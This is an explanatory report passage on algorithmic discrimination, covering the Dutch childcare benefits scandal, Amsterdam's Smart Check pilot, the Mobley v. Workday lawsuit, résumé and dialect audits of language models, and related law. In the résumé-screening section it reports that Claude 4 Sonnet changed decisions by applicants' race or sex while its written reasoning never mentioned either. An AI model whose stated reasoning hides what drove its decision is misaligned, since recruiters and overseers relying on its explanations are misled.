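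*Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* provides stronger evidence of an effect, from 25,380 assessments of dental X-rays. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended slightly more invasive treatment for Black patients than for white patients and predicted slightly worse outcomes. These differences were very unlikely to be due to chance.

A model can also associate diseases with race in ways that these experiments do not test. *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* used OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 to invent 36,000 patients with 18 medical conditions. For every condition, the racial mix differed significantly from published US figures, and both models included too many Black patients for most conditions. Medical students taught with these cases could learn to expect those diseases in Black patients and overlook them in others.

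## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch government resigned in January 2021 because its tax authority had falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. The authority used a learned model to choose which claims to check. Unlike COMPAS and the health-care score, which left race out of their inputs, this model explicitly used citizenship. The model could not have ruined a family by itself, and most of the damage came after it had selected a claim, from officials' decisions, a strict repayment rule and court rulings.

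### How the model scored a claim

The Dutch state pays part of the childcare costs of parents who work or study, from a third for families with high incomes to 96% for some of the poorest. It pays in advance and calculates the entitlement later, so it often has to reclaim money. From 2011 the tax authority focused more and more on fraud. Pressure to tackle fraud grew after a criminal gang brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names.

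In 2013 the authority introduced a "risk classification model". Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how it worked. Developers compared past claims that officials had classed as correct or incorrect and derived several dozen risk factors, each worth a number of points. The points for a new claim added up to its risk score. The system approved low-scoring claims automatically and sent the highest-scoring ones to an official. It was also self-learning, so it could change how it scored claims without anyone reprogramming it.

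One factor was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no". Suppose, with invented numbers, that officials check every claim above 60 points and that not being Dutch adds eight. Two mothers, one Dutch and one foreign, submit otherwise identical claims that score 55 before citizenship is counted. The foreign mother's score rises to 63, so officials investigate her, while the Dutch mother gets her money.

The government told Amnesty that considering citizenship did not mean using nationality as a risk factor. That is hard to accept, because whether an applicant was a Dutch citizen changed the risk score, although the model did not distinguish between foreign nationalities. An article in the AI Incident Database, citing the newspaper Trouw, describes dual nationality as a big risk indicator. A yes/no question about Dutch citizenship would not identify Dutch citizens with a second nationality, so the article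 may be describing another factor or the officials' own searches.

The label was also a poor measure of fraud. The model learned to find claims that resembled incorrect ones, and a claim can be incorrect because a parent forgot to sign it. Checking foreign parents more often could start the kind of feedback loop described in the opening section.

### From a high score to a debt

Officials did not learn why a claim had scored highly, so they could not explain it to the parents. According to the same article, it is unclear why one mother, Leysner, was caught up in the affair. In an invented example of how the steps fitted together, Ama, a Ghanaian citizen living legally in Rotterdam, has childcare costs of €16,000 a year. The state pays 96%, or €15,360, and she must pay the other €640. One year she pays only €440.

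1. The model gives Ama's claim a high score, partly because she is not Dutch, and her payments stop at once.
2. An official asks her to prove that she is entitled to the benefit. She asks what is missing and gets no answer.
3. The official finds the €200 shortfall and labels her a fraudster. She loses the whole benefit and must repay €15,360, about 77 times what she had failed to pay.
4. Because she owes more than €3,000, the authority also records "deliberate intent or gross negligence" without checking. She can no longer repay in instalments.

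A rich family with the same costs and shortfall would owe about €5,300. The rule was therefore harshest on low-income families, who had received the most help and were least able to repay it, and some families lost their homes.

### The model, the officials, the law and the courts

The model was responsible for the first step. If an official had then asked Ama for the missing €200 and restarted her payments, she would still have been treated unequally and gone some weeks without money, but she would not have had a ruinous debt.

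Officials chose to treat small errors as fraud and refused to explain their decisions. They also had a financial incentive, because the authority had to recover enough money to cover the cost of its fraud checks. Some of their discrimination did not involve the model. After a fraud alert concerning 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 Ghanaian applicants, at least 97% of whom were not part of the alert.

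The tax authority read the benefits law as requiring full repayment even for a small shortfall. The Council of State, the highest court for disputes over these benefits, upheld that reading for years. In October 2019 it ruled instead that the authority had to consider whether full repayment was proportionate.

Removing citizenship from the model would not have helped a Dutch mother with the same €200 shortfall. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) also stresses that the scandal was much broader than the algorithm. But foreign parents would still have faced more checks under a milder repayment rule.

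### How the affair came to light

In 2016 a childminding agency in Eindhoven discovered that the tax authority kept parents' second nationalities in a spreadsheet, according to Nextens, a Dutch tax publisher. A day-care centre in Almere complained that half of its parents had lost their benefit and that almost all of those parents were of foreign origin. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the authority for treating 232 families harshly. Reporting by Trouw and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws later turned these complaints into a national scandal.

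The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, received a tip in April 2017. That July, the tax authority assured the regulator in writing that it held no data on Dutch applicants' second nationalities and did not use nationality to select claims for extra checks. The head of the benefits department conceded only in April 2019 that this was incorrect or incomplete, according to the regulator's July 2020 report, *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*.

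A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that parents had suffered an "unprecedented injustice". It found violations of basic principles of the rule of law and blamed parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority. The cabinet admitted that parents with foreign or dual nationality had been more likely to face investigation. It resigned on 15 January 2021, two months before a scheduled election, and stayed on as a caretaker government.

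### Nationality, ethnic origin and race

The regulator found three uses of the data unlawful: keeping records of Dutch parents' second nationalities, using citizenship in the model's scoring, and searching by nationality for organised fraud. It also found the scoring and the searches discriminatory, because they treated people differently by nationality without an objective justification. Computable reported that the regulator fined the finance minister, who was responsible for the tax authority, €2.75 million. In 2022 the regulator added a €3.7 million fine over a separate fraud blacklist.

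Amnesty went further and called the model racial profiling, arguing that nationality can be part of what defines an ethnic group. But nationality and ethnicity overlap only partly, since the citizenship factor added points for a white German and none for a Dutch citizen of Surinamese descent. The evidence about ethnic origin is clearer where officials selected people by hand. They called one group of families with Caribbean roots an "Antillean nest". People from the Dutch Caribbean islands are normally Dutch citizens, so the citizenship factor would not have flagged them.

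The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights has ruled on individual complaints of discrimination by race, which in Dutch equality law includes descent and ethnic origin. The government's progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (Palmen, 2026), lists 31 rulings by the end of 2025. The institute found indirect discrimination in 27 cases, direct discrimination in one and none in three. These figures do not show how common discrimination was, since the cases came from people who chose to complain, but they establish that there was discrimination by race, not only by nationality.

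### The cost of compensation

By the end of 2025, 69,577 parents had applied for compensation and the government had recognised 43,753 of them as victims. Each is entitled to at least €30,000, and the average award was about €40,400. The count covers parents the benefits system wronged, so it can't show how many of them the model had selected.

The number of genuine victims is disputed. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) summarises an investigation by the newspaper NRC, in which seven people closely involved in the assessments said that the government had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents. If they are right, fewer than 24,000 of the recognised parents were genuine victims. The government will not ask for the money back. By March 2026 it had also recognised 14,805 parents whom a quick first check had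 rejected, according to the Eerste Kamer (2026), the Dutch senate. The totals alone don't show whether the first check was too strict or the full assessment too generous.

In February 2026 the budget for the whole operation was €11.3 billion. The awards described above make up about €1.8 billion (16%) of that. The rest is for further damages, debts, payments to children and former partners, local support and administration, which employed the equivalent of 1,889 full-time staff. By October the budget was approaching €12 billion, though the government had not yet spent all of it, according to NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*. Sandra Palmen, the minister in charge, was among the officials who had warned early about the injustice.

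Palmen wants to finish by the end of 2027. Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026) reports that the government is likely to miss this target, and that a year's delay would cost about €200 million. Four in five parents who seek further damages choose a foundation that was settling about 300 claims a month in September but needed to settle at least 675, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026).

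On 25 November 2026 the district court in The Hague published a judgment holding the state liable for harm to the children of one affected parent. The ruling could add to the state's costs. In *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) put parliamentary questions about it to the government.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

In 2021 Amsterdam began developing Smart Check, a model meant to select welfare applications for investigation without discriminating. It used 15 pieces of information about each application and excluded sensitive characteristics such as nationality. The city chose an "explainable boosting machine", which calculates a score mostly by adding up a separate effect for each input, so people can see what raised the score. According to the public algorithm register of Overheid.nl, the city trained the model on past applications, and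 an employee checked the applications the model flagged.

Mark reports in *Amsterdam's AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare* that in early tests the model wrongly flagged migrants and men more often than other applicants. Leaving out nationality had not prevented this, presumably because other inputs acted as proxies for it. The city then reweighted the training data, changing how much each past case counted.

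Suppose officials had investigated 30 of 100 past applications from migrants and 15 of 100 from Dutch nationals. At equal rates, they would have investigated 22.5 in each group. A common method gives each investigated migrant a weight of 22.5/30 = 0.75 and each investigated Dutch national a weight of 22.5/15 = 1.5. An investigated Dutch national then counts twice as much as an investigated migrant, and the model no longer learns that migrants are more suspicious. But because the weights are based on past applications, the correction can be too weak or too strong if new applicants differ from earlier ones.

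When Amsterdam tried the adjusted model on real applications, the errors had shifted to Dutch nationals and women, and the city abandoned it. The city's entry in the register had listed equal treatment among the pilot's advantages, based on its own bias analysis. That analysis used past data and did not predict how the model would perform in use.

The Pulitzer Center reports that city officials had believed they could prevent fraud while protecting citizens' rights. In their defence, they tested the model on a limited scale, stopped when it failed and gave several versions of it to journalists. Mark concludes that the project proved algorithms can discriminate "faster, and with greater confidence". One failed pilot is weak evidence for such a general claim, and past officials may have been biased too. MIT Technology Review, one of the outlets that examined the model, found no simple answer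 to whether such systems can work as promised. Even with a successful model, the city would have had to choose between the conflicting fairness measures in the COMPAS dispute and decide how much suspicion welfare applicants should face.

### What the law requires of public risk models

Dutch agencies may use risk models, but several sets of rules limit them. Under EU data protection law, an agency may process a person's nationality only where its task requires it. A benefits office may need to know a foreign parent's nationality to check whether they are living in the country legally, but the regulator found that the office did not need this information to choose whom to investigate. The same law restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect people. Adding a human reviewer may not avoid this restriction, because the EU's top court ruled in 2023 that a score can itself count as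 such a decision if others rely heavily on it.

Equality law also bans direct and indirect discrimination. The EU's Race Equality Directive covers social benefits but excludes different treatment based on nationality, so a parent who relies on it must show that using citizenship as a factor disadvantaged an ethnic group. Human rights law requires openness. In 2020 a Dutch court stopped SyRI, a system for detecting welfare fraud, because it violated the European Convention on Human Rights, as *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024) recounts. The court objected partly because outsiders could not check how the system worked.

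The EU's AI Act classes AI as high-risk if public authorities use it to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, or to reduce, withdraw or reclaim them. Developers of these systems must examine their training data for bias, document how the system works and make human oversight possible. Public agencies must assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before using it, and people can ask for an explanation of decisions based on it. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest.

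Simple scoring rules written by people may fall outside the Act's definition of AI but can discriminate just as badly. From 2012 to 2023, the Dutch student finance agency used such rules to score more than 350,000 students and decide whose grants to check. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) reports that the government apologised in 2024 for indirect discrimination against students with a non-European background. Data protection and equality law apply to these rules whether or not they count as AI.

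In 2021 Amnesty asked for an explicit ban on scoring people for suspected fraud using nationality, ethnicity or proxies for either, but the AI Act contains no such ban. NL Times (2026) reported that in May 2026 a commission urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling in the Netherlands because of the risk of discrimination.

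## Hiring tools and language models

The Dutch tax authority ran its own model and was held responsible for it. In American hiring, one company usually builds the screening software and thousands of employers use it, so it is less clear who is responsible for discrimination. *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal lawsuit in California, is the leading test of that question. Some studies of how language models judge job applicants found that the models favoured White applicants, others found that they favoured Black applicants, and one large recent study found no reliable difference.

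### What Derek Mobley alleges

Workday sells software that employers use to collect and screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the company in February 2023. By his account, summarised in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform from 2017 onwards, and every employer turned him down. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Hewlett Packard rejected him for another job that allegedly had the same requirements as the contract work he was already doing there.

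Mobley's résumé lists a 1995 degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college for men. He argues that software could infer his race from the college and his age from the year. *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate* (Columbus' BIN 1230, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs also allege Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing staff, which could teach it to prefer similar people. Workday disputes this, and told Fortune (2025) that its tools only compare an applicant's qualifications with the employer's requirements and that it does not train them to use or identify race, age or disability. Even if that is correct, a tool could disadvantage Black applicants through proxies such as the college they attended.

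Mobley brought his race claim under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers employment, and his age claim under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act. He also has a disability claim, and the lawsuit now includes sex discrimination claims. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination because knowing that a tool has unequal effects does not amount to intending them. The remaining race and age claims allege disparate impact.

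### Why a software supplier may be liable

Workday argued that anti-discrimination law did not apply to it because it only supplied software. But the federal statutes define an employer to include "any agent" of that employer. Lin reasoned that employers who let Workday's tools reject applicants have handed part of their traditional role to the company, which can then be liable as their agent. She said a spreadsheet's maker would not be the agent of an employer who used it to remove everyone over 40, because the program takes no part in deciding whom to hire.

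She also asked Workday's lawyer about a hypothetical supplier that secretly screens out graduates of historically Black colleges. Its employer clients would not know, so they would have no discriminatory intent. If the supplier could not be liable either, nobody could be held liable for the deliberate discrimination.

In June 2026 Lin also allowed claims under California law to proceed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that a supplier is directly liable under that law for its own part in hiring, whether or not its customers are also liable. Lin dismissed one plaintiff's new claim of discrimination against Asian Americans only because the plaintiff had not obtained permission to add it.

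### Where the case stands and what remains unproved

The age claim has advanced further than the race claim. In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed applicants over 40 to join the claim as a group, and she later included people whose applications had gone through HiredScore, a tool Workday had acquired, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. More than 15,000 people have joined. In March 2026 she rejected Workday's argument that the age law does not let job applicants sue over disparate impact, HR Dive reported. In July she refused to let Workday appeal that ruling immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

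The plaintiffs asked on 14 September 2026 to bring class actions, including one over race. Workday opposed this on 10 November and also asked Judge Lin to break up the age group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI scored the great majority of the 15,000, and that the plaintiffs' own expert declined to give an opinion on causation. Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

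Workday also says that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. If those figures are right, fewer than a fifth of these employers used any of the disputed features. But unsuccessful applicants everywhere are rejected or hear nothing, so the comparison does not show that rejection rates were equal.

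No court has found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone. In the 2024 ruling, Lin assumed that Mobley's allegations were true. Mobley has not yet proved that the software scored his applications, that it rejected Black applicants more often than equally qualified white ones, or that it caused his rejections.

His 100 rejections are suggestive but don't prove much on their own. The plaintiffs say that in 2024 employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday and made more than 27 million offers, about one for every 13 applications. At that rate, an average applicant would have about a 1 in 2,700 chance of being rejected 100 times in a row. Workday handles so many applications that this would still happen to many people by chance. The odds also vary greatly between jobs and applicants.

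### Résumés that differ only in the name

In a résumé audit, researchers submit applications that are identical except for the name, which they choose to suggest a race or sex. Economists first used the method on human employers. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan reported in 2004 that résumés with distinctively White names received 50% more callbacks in Boston and Chicago than the same résumés with distinctively Black names.

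In 2024 Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan tested three language models that convert documents into embeddings. They compared more than 500 résumés with more than 500 job descriptions, treating a closer match as a better candidate. The models significantly favoured white-associated names in 85.1% of the statistical tests and female-associated names in 11.1%. The 85.1% is a share of tests, not a white applicant's chance of beating a Black one. The models never favoured names associated with Black men over those associated with white men.

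Later audits of chat models mostly found smaller gaps, often in the opposite direction. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked 14 models to decide, yes or no, whether to call an applicant. They gave each model 24,024 pairs of profiles that were identical except that one had a Black-associated name and the other a White-associated name. The table shows their results for models from OpenAI and Meta.

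| Model | Released | Difference in callback rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 2.12 points in favour of White names |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 0.61 points in favour of Black names |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 3.01 points in favour of Black names |
| Llama-3.3-70B | November 2024 | No significant difference |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | No significant difference |

GPT-3.5-turbo gave both applicants in a pair the same answer about 94% of the time. In the other pairs, it selected only the White-named applicant 953 times and only the Black-named applicant 443 times, a gap of 2.12 percentage points across all 24,024 pairs. No later model significantly favoured White names, and most of them favoured women.

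Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to align their models first reversed the old bias and then moved the models towards neutrality. That is plausible, but the panel included only one model from 2023, and the two Llama models from 2024 gave quite different results. The models also received little information about each job beyond its title, employer and location, and a fuller description might have changed their answers.

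In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) found no reliable racial gap in five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They sent the models 40,726 requests about job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients, again changing only the name. None of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

Before that correction, the models had rated Black-named job applicants 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale, so a small preference may exist. The researchers also ruled out a ranking penalty in hiring as large as the largest in an earlier study of charitable aid. But they used only 12 basic profiles in each field and switched off the models' reasoning where they could. Their results do not show that any employer's system is fair.

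### How the set-up can change or reverse the result

Adding ordinary details about an employer to a prompt can produce a racial bias that doesn't appear in a simpler test. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) told models not to discriminate and asked them to screen real résumés under different names. With a short prompt, the racial gap was close to zero. When the prompt also included Meta's name, location and description of its culture, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash invited Black-named applicants to interview 6 to 9 percentage points more often than White-named ones.

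The gap disappeared when the models had to reason before answering, but returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Across the experiments, gaps reached 12 points, always in favour of Black and female applicants. Meta's description included phrases about welcoming people from all backgrounds, but removing them made little difference.

A recruiter who read only the models' explanations would not have noticed the bias. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the researchers changed the applicant's apparent race or sex, but its written reasoning never mentioned either.

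Karvonen and Marks also removed the names and added membership of a college alumni group. The models they tested this way favoured applicants connected with Morehouse or Howard, another historically Black university, over those connected with Georgetown or Emory. This supports Mobley's claim that software can use a college as a proxy for race, although he alleges bias in the opposite direction. The researchers did not test Workday's tools.

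An audit's result also depends on what the model is asked. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models were more likely to hire women but recommended lower pay for them. An auditor who asked only about hiring would conclude that the models favoured women and would miss the difference in pay. In *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), some models rated the same résumé lower with a name than without one, and others rated it higher.

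The scoring method can also change the results. The earlier study of charitable aid found that models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking several together. Vohra and Ravikiran did not find this reversal in hiring. They found that models ranked the first applicant in a list of four higher, by 0.11 places on average. This was about twice the largest effect of race on the rankings, although the difference between the two effects could be due to chance.

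When the researchers compared the same applications under Black and White names, rewording the instructions changed the difference in ratings by only 0.01 points. In a subset of the data, the rewording had appeared to lower the ratings of Black-named applicants by 0.32 points relative to White-named ones, but this was misleading because the Black and White names in that subset were attached to different applications.

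### Removing names and editing the model

Instructions not to discriminate are unreliable, as the experiment with Meta's description shows. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reached a similar conclusion in a test based on Japanese companies, where five models favoured women. Telling the models to be fair did not remove the bias, but removing the names closed nearly all of the gap.

Names are easy to remove from résumés, but other clues to an applicant's race remain. Young and Matthews cite a study in which nine models could detect demographic identity from the prose of résumés without names. Removing every college, club and turn of phrase that might reveal race would also remove information an employer needs.

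Karvonen and Marks instead changed the models' internal activity. They compared a model's average activity for Black and White applicants to find a direction in its internal numbers that carried information about race. Suppose the average position along that direction is 4 for White applicants and 2 for Black applicants. The method moves everyone to 3, so this signal can no longer affect the decision. Gaps fell below 2.5 points in every test and usually below one point. The method lowered general test scores by at most 3.7 points. It also requires access to the model's internals, which employers who rent a closed model do not have.

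An employer may use a model only to summarise applications, which makes bias harder to measure. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) analysed nearly one million AI summaries of résumés. The facts stayed largely the same when the name changed, but the praise and criticism sometimes shifted, mostly in unusually positive or negative summaries. In a simulated hiring process, these shifts helped and hurt applicants about equally. If ten Black applicants lost an interview because of their names and ten other Black applicants gained one, an audit of the average would still show no gap.

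### Whether recruiters follow a biased recommendation

Workday says its customers keep full control over hiring decisions. This protects applicants only if recruiters recognise and correct bad recommendations. In a 2025 experiment, Wilson, Caliskan and two colleagues asked 528 people to choose between applicants using simulated AI recommendations. Without AI, or with unbiased AI, participants chose applicants from different racial groups at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, they chose applicants from that group up to 90% of the time. *BiasLab* (2026) cites this result as a reason to test such systems before use.

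The 90% is the highest figure, not the average. The participants were also not choosing people they would have to work with, so experienced recruiters with more time might resist the software more often. But recruiters are also under pressure to process many applications quickly, which could make them rely on it more.

Evidence from a real recruitment platform suggests that people can improve on an algorithm if they do some of the searching themselves. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compared recruiters who searched a database of CVs, software that matched candidates to jobs, and a combination of the two. Recruiters' lists were fairer by gender than those the software produced alone, and more deliberation led to fairer results. The study did not measure race. Its results are compatible with the experiment's, because a recruiter who searches independently has not already seen the software's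 recommendation.

### Judgements based on dialect

The way a person writes can suggest their race even when nothing else does. Valentin Hofmann and three colleagues tested this in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, published in Nature in 2024. Their prompts did not mention race. They used posts in African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar that many Black Americans speak, and versions with the same meaning in Standard American English. For example, "he be working late" in African American English means "he usually works late" in Standard American English.

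The researchers asked five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, to describe the person who had written each text. They measured how the dialect affected the probability of each possible adjective:

association = average of log(probability after the African American English text / probability after the standard text)

If a model gives "lazy" a probability of 2% after the first text, in African American English, and 1% after the second, the ratio is 2 and its logarithm is about 0.69. A positive average of these logarithms means that the model associates the adjective more with African American English. The models associated the dialect with words such as "lazy", "dirty" and "stupid". Hofmann and colleagues found these associations more negative than any recorded in surveys of Americans' racial stereotypes going back to 1933.

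When the researchers asked about Black people directly, the newer models gave much more favourable answers, including "intelligent" and "passionate". Training with human feedback, which developers use to make chatbots helpful and inoffensive, had improved these open statements but not the hidden associations. A company that tested its chatbot only with direct questions about Black people would have missed those associations.

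The associations also affected decisions. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs, such as cook or guard, and speakers of Standard American English with jobs such as professor or economist. In two further experiments, the models judged hypothetical defendants, and the only evidence was a text the defendant had written.

| Decision | African American English | Standard American English |
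|---|---|---|
| Convicted of an unspecified crime | 68.7% | 62.1% |
| Sentenced to death for murder | 27.7% | 22.8% |

One objection to the study is that its task is artificial, since no court decides a case from a single post. The models had no other information about the person, and a work history or real evidence might greatly reduce the effect of dialect. Another objection is that the models might have reacted to informal language instead of dialect associated with Black people. Hofmann and colleagues tested other dialects and other departures from standard English, and concluded that a general bias against non-standard writing did not explain their results.

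Most people write their résumés in standard English, so dialect probably matters more when software analyses a chat or a recorded interview. The 2026 name audits do not show whether current models still react to dialect, and Vohra and Ravikiran caution that their finding may not hold for it. A 2025 study of German dialects, co-written by Hofmann, found that newer models also associated dialect speakers with negative traits and treated them worse in simulated decisions. But in that study, openly labelling someone a dialect speaker increased the bias more than using the dialect did. Whether models show hidden prejudice against a group while making favourable open statements about it may therefore depend on whether developers have trained them to discuss that group carefully.

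### How a plaintiff shows disparate impact

To start a disparate impact case, a plaintiff must identify a practice and show that it caused a significant disadvantage for a protected group. Under Title VII, the employer can then defend the practice as job-related and necessary for the business. The plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an equally useful alternative with less unequal effects.

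Federal guidelines from 1978 offer a rough test for the size of a disadvantage, based on the ratio of one group's selection rate to that of the group with the highest rate. A ratio below 0.8 counts as evidence of adverse impact. If an employer interviews 30% of white applicants and 20% of Black applicants, the ratio is 0.67. A two-point gap gives a ratio of 0.96 if the rates are 50% and 48%, but only 0.8 if they are 10% and 8%, so a modest bias matters more when software selects only a small share of applicants.

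Applicants rarely know these rates, because employers and suppliers hold the data. Mobley could begin his case with his own rejections and research on similar software, but he will need much stronger evidence to win. He has to show what Workday's tools did with real applications, so a name audit of a chatbot would not be enough.

President Trump's April 2025 order against disparate-impact liability also covers the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces employment discrimination law. The agency published guidance on assessing adverse impact in hiring algorithms but later deleted it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. The EEOC supported Mobley with a brief in 2024 but had never brought its own case over an employer's use of AI, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026).

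The law firm Fisher Phillips explains that the order does not stop private lawsuits such as Mobley's. Agencies could change the Title VI regulations on their own, but Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, so only Congress or the courts can remove it from employment law. Private plaintiffs still need enough money or legal help to obtain the data, and most rejected applicants have neither.

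### Rules in New York City, Colorado and Europe

New York City has required independent bias audits of some hiring tools since July 2023. Under Local Law 144, an employer must publish selection ratios by sex, race and ethnicity, and tell applicants that it uses such a tool. The law does not set a minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the software. It also does not require testing for age or disability bias. It applies only to tools that replace human judgement or substantially assist it, which leaves employers room to decide that theirs are not covered.

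Violations can cost up to $1,500 a day, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). But the state comptroller criticised the city's enforcement in a December 2025 audit. The city had reviewed 32 companies and found one violation, while the auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies.

Colorado passed a broader law in 2024. It required developers and users of high-risk AI, including hiring software, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. It also gave rejected applicants a right to an explanation and a chance to appeal. After businesses objected, the legislature postponed the start from February to 30 June 2026 to reconsider the rules. The 2024 text may therefore not describe employers' current duties. Mills reports that a Connecticut law, in force since 1 October 2026, prevents employers from using AI as a defence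 against a discrimination claim.

The EU's AI Act classes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Suppliers must assess it before sale and monitor it afterwards, and employers must assign trained people to oversee it. The same proposal that would postpone the duties for benefits systems would also postpone these, to December 2027 at the latest. European equality law already prohibits indirect discrimination in hiring, so a rejected applicant can bring a claim before these duties take effect.
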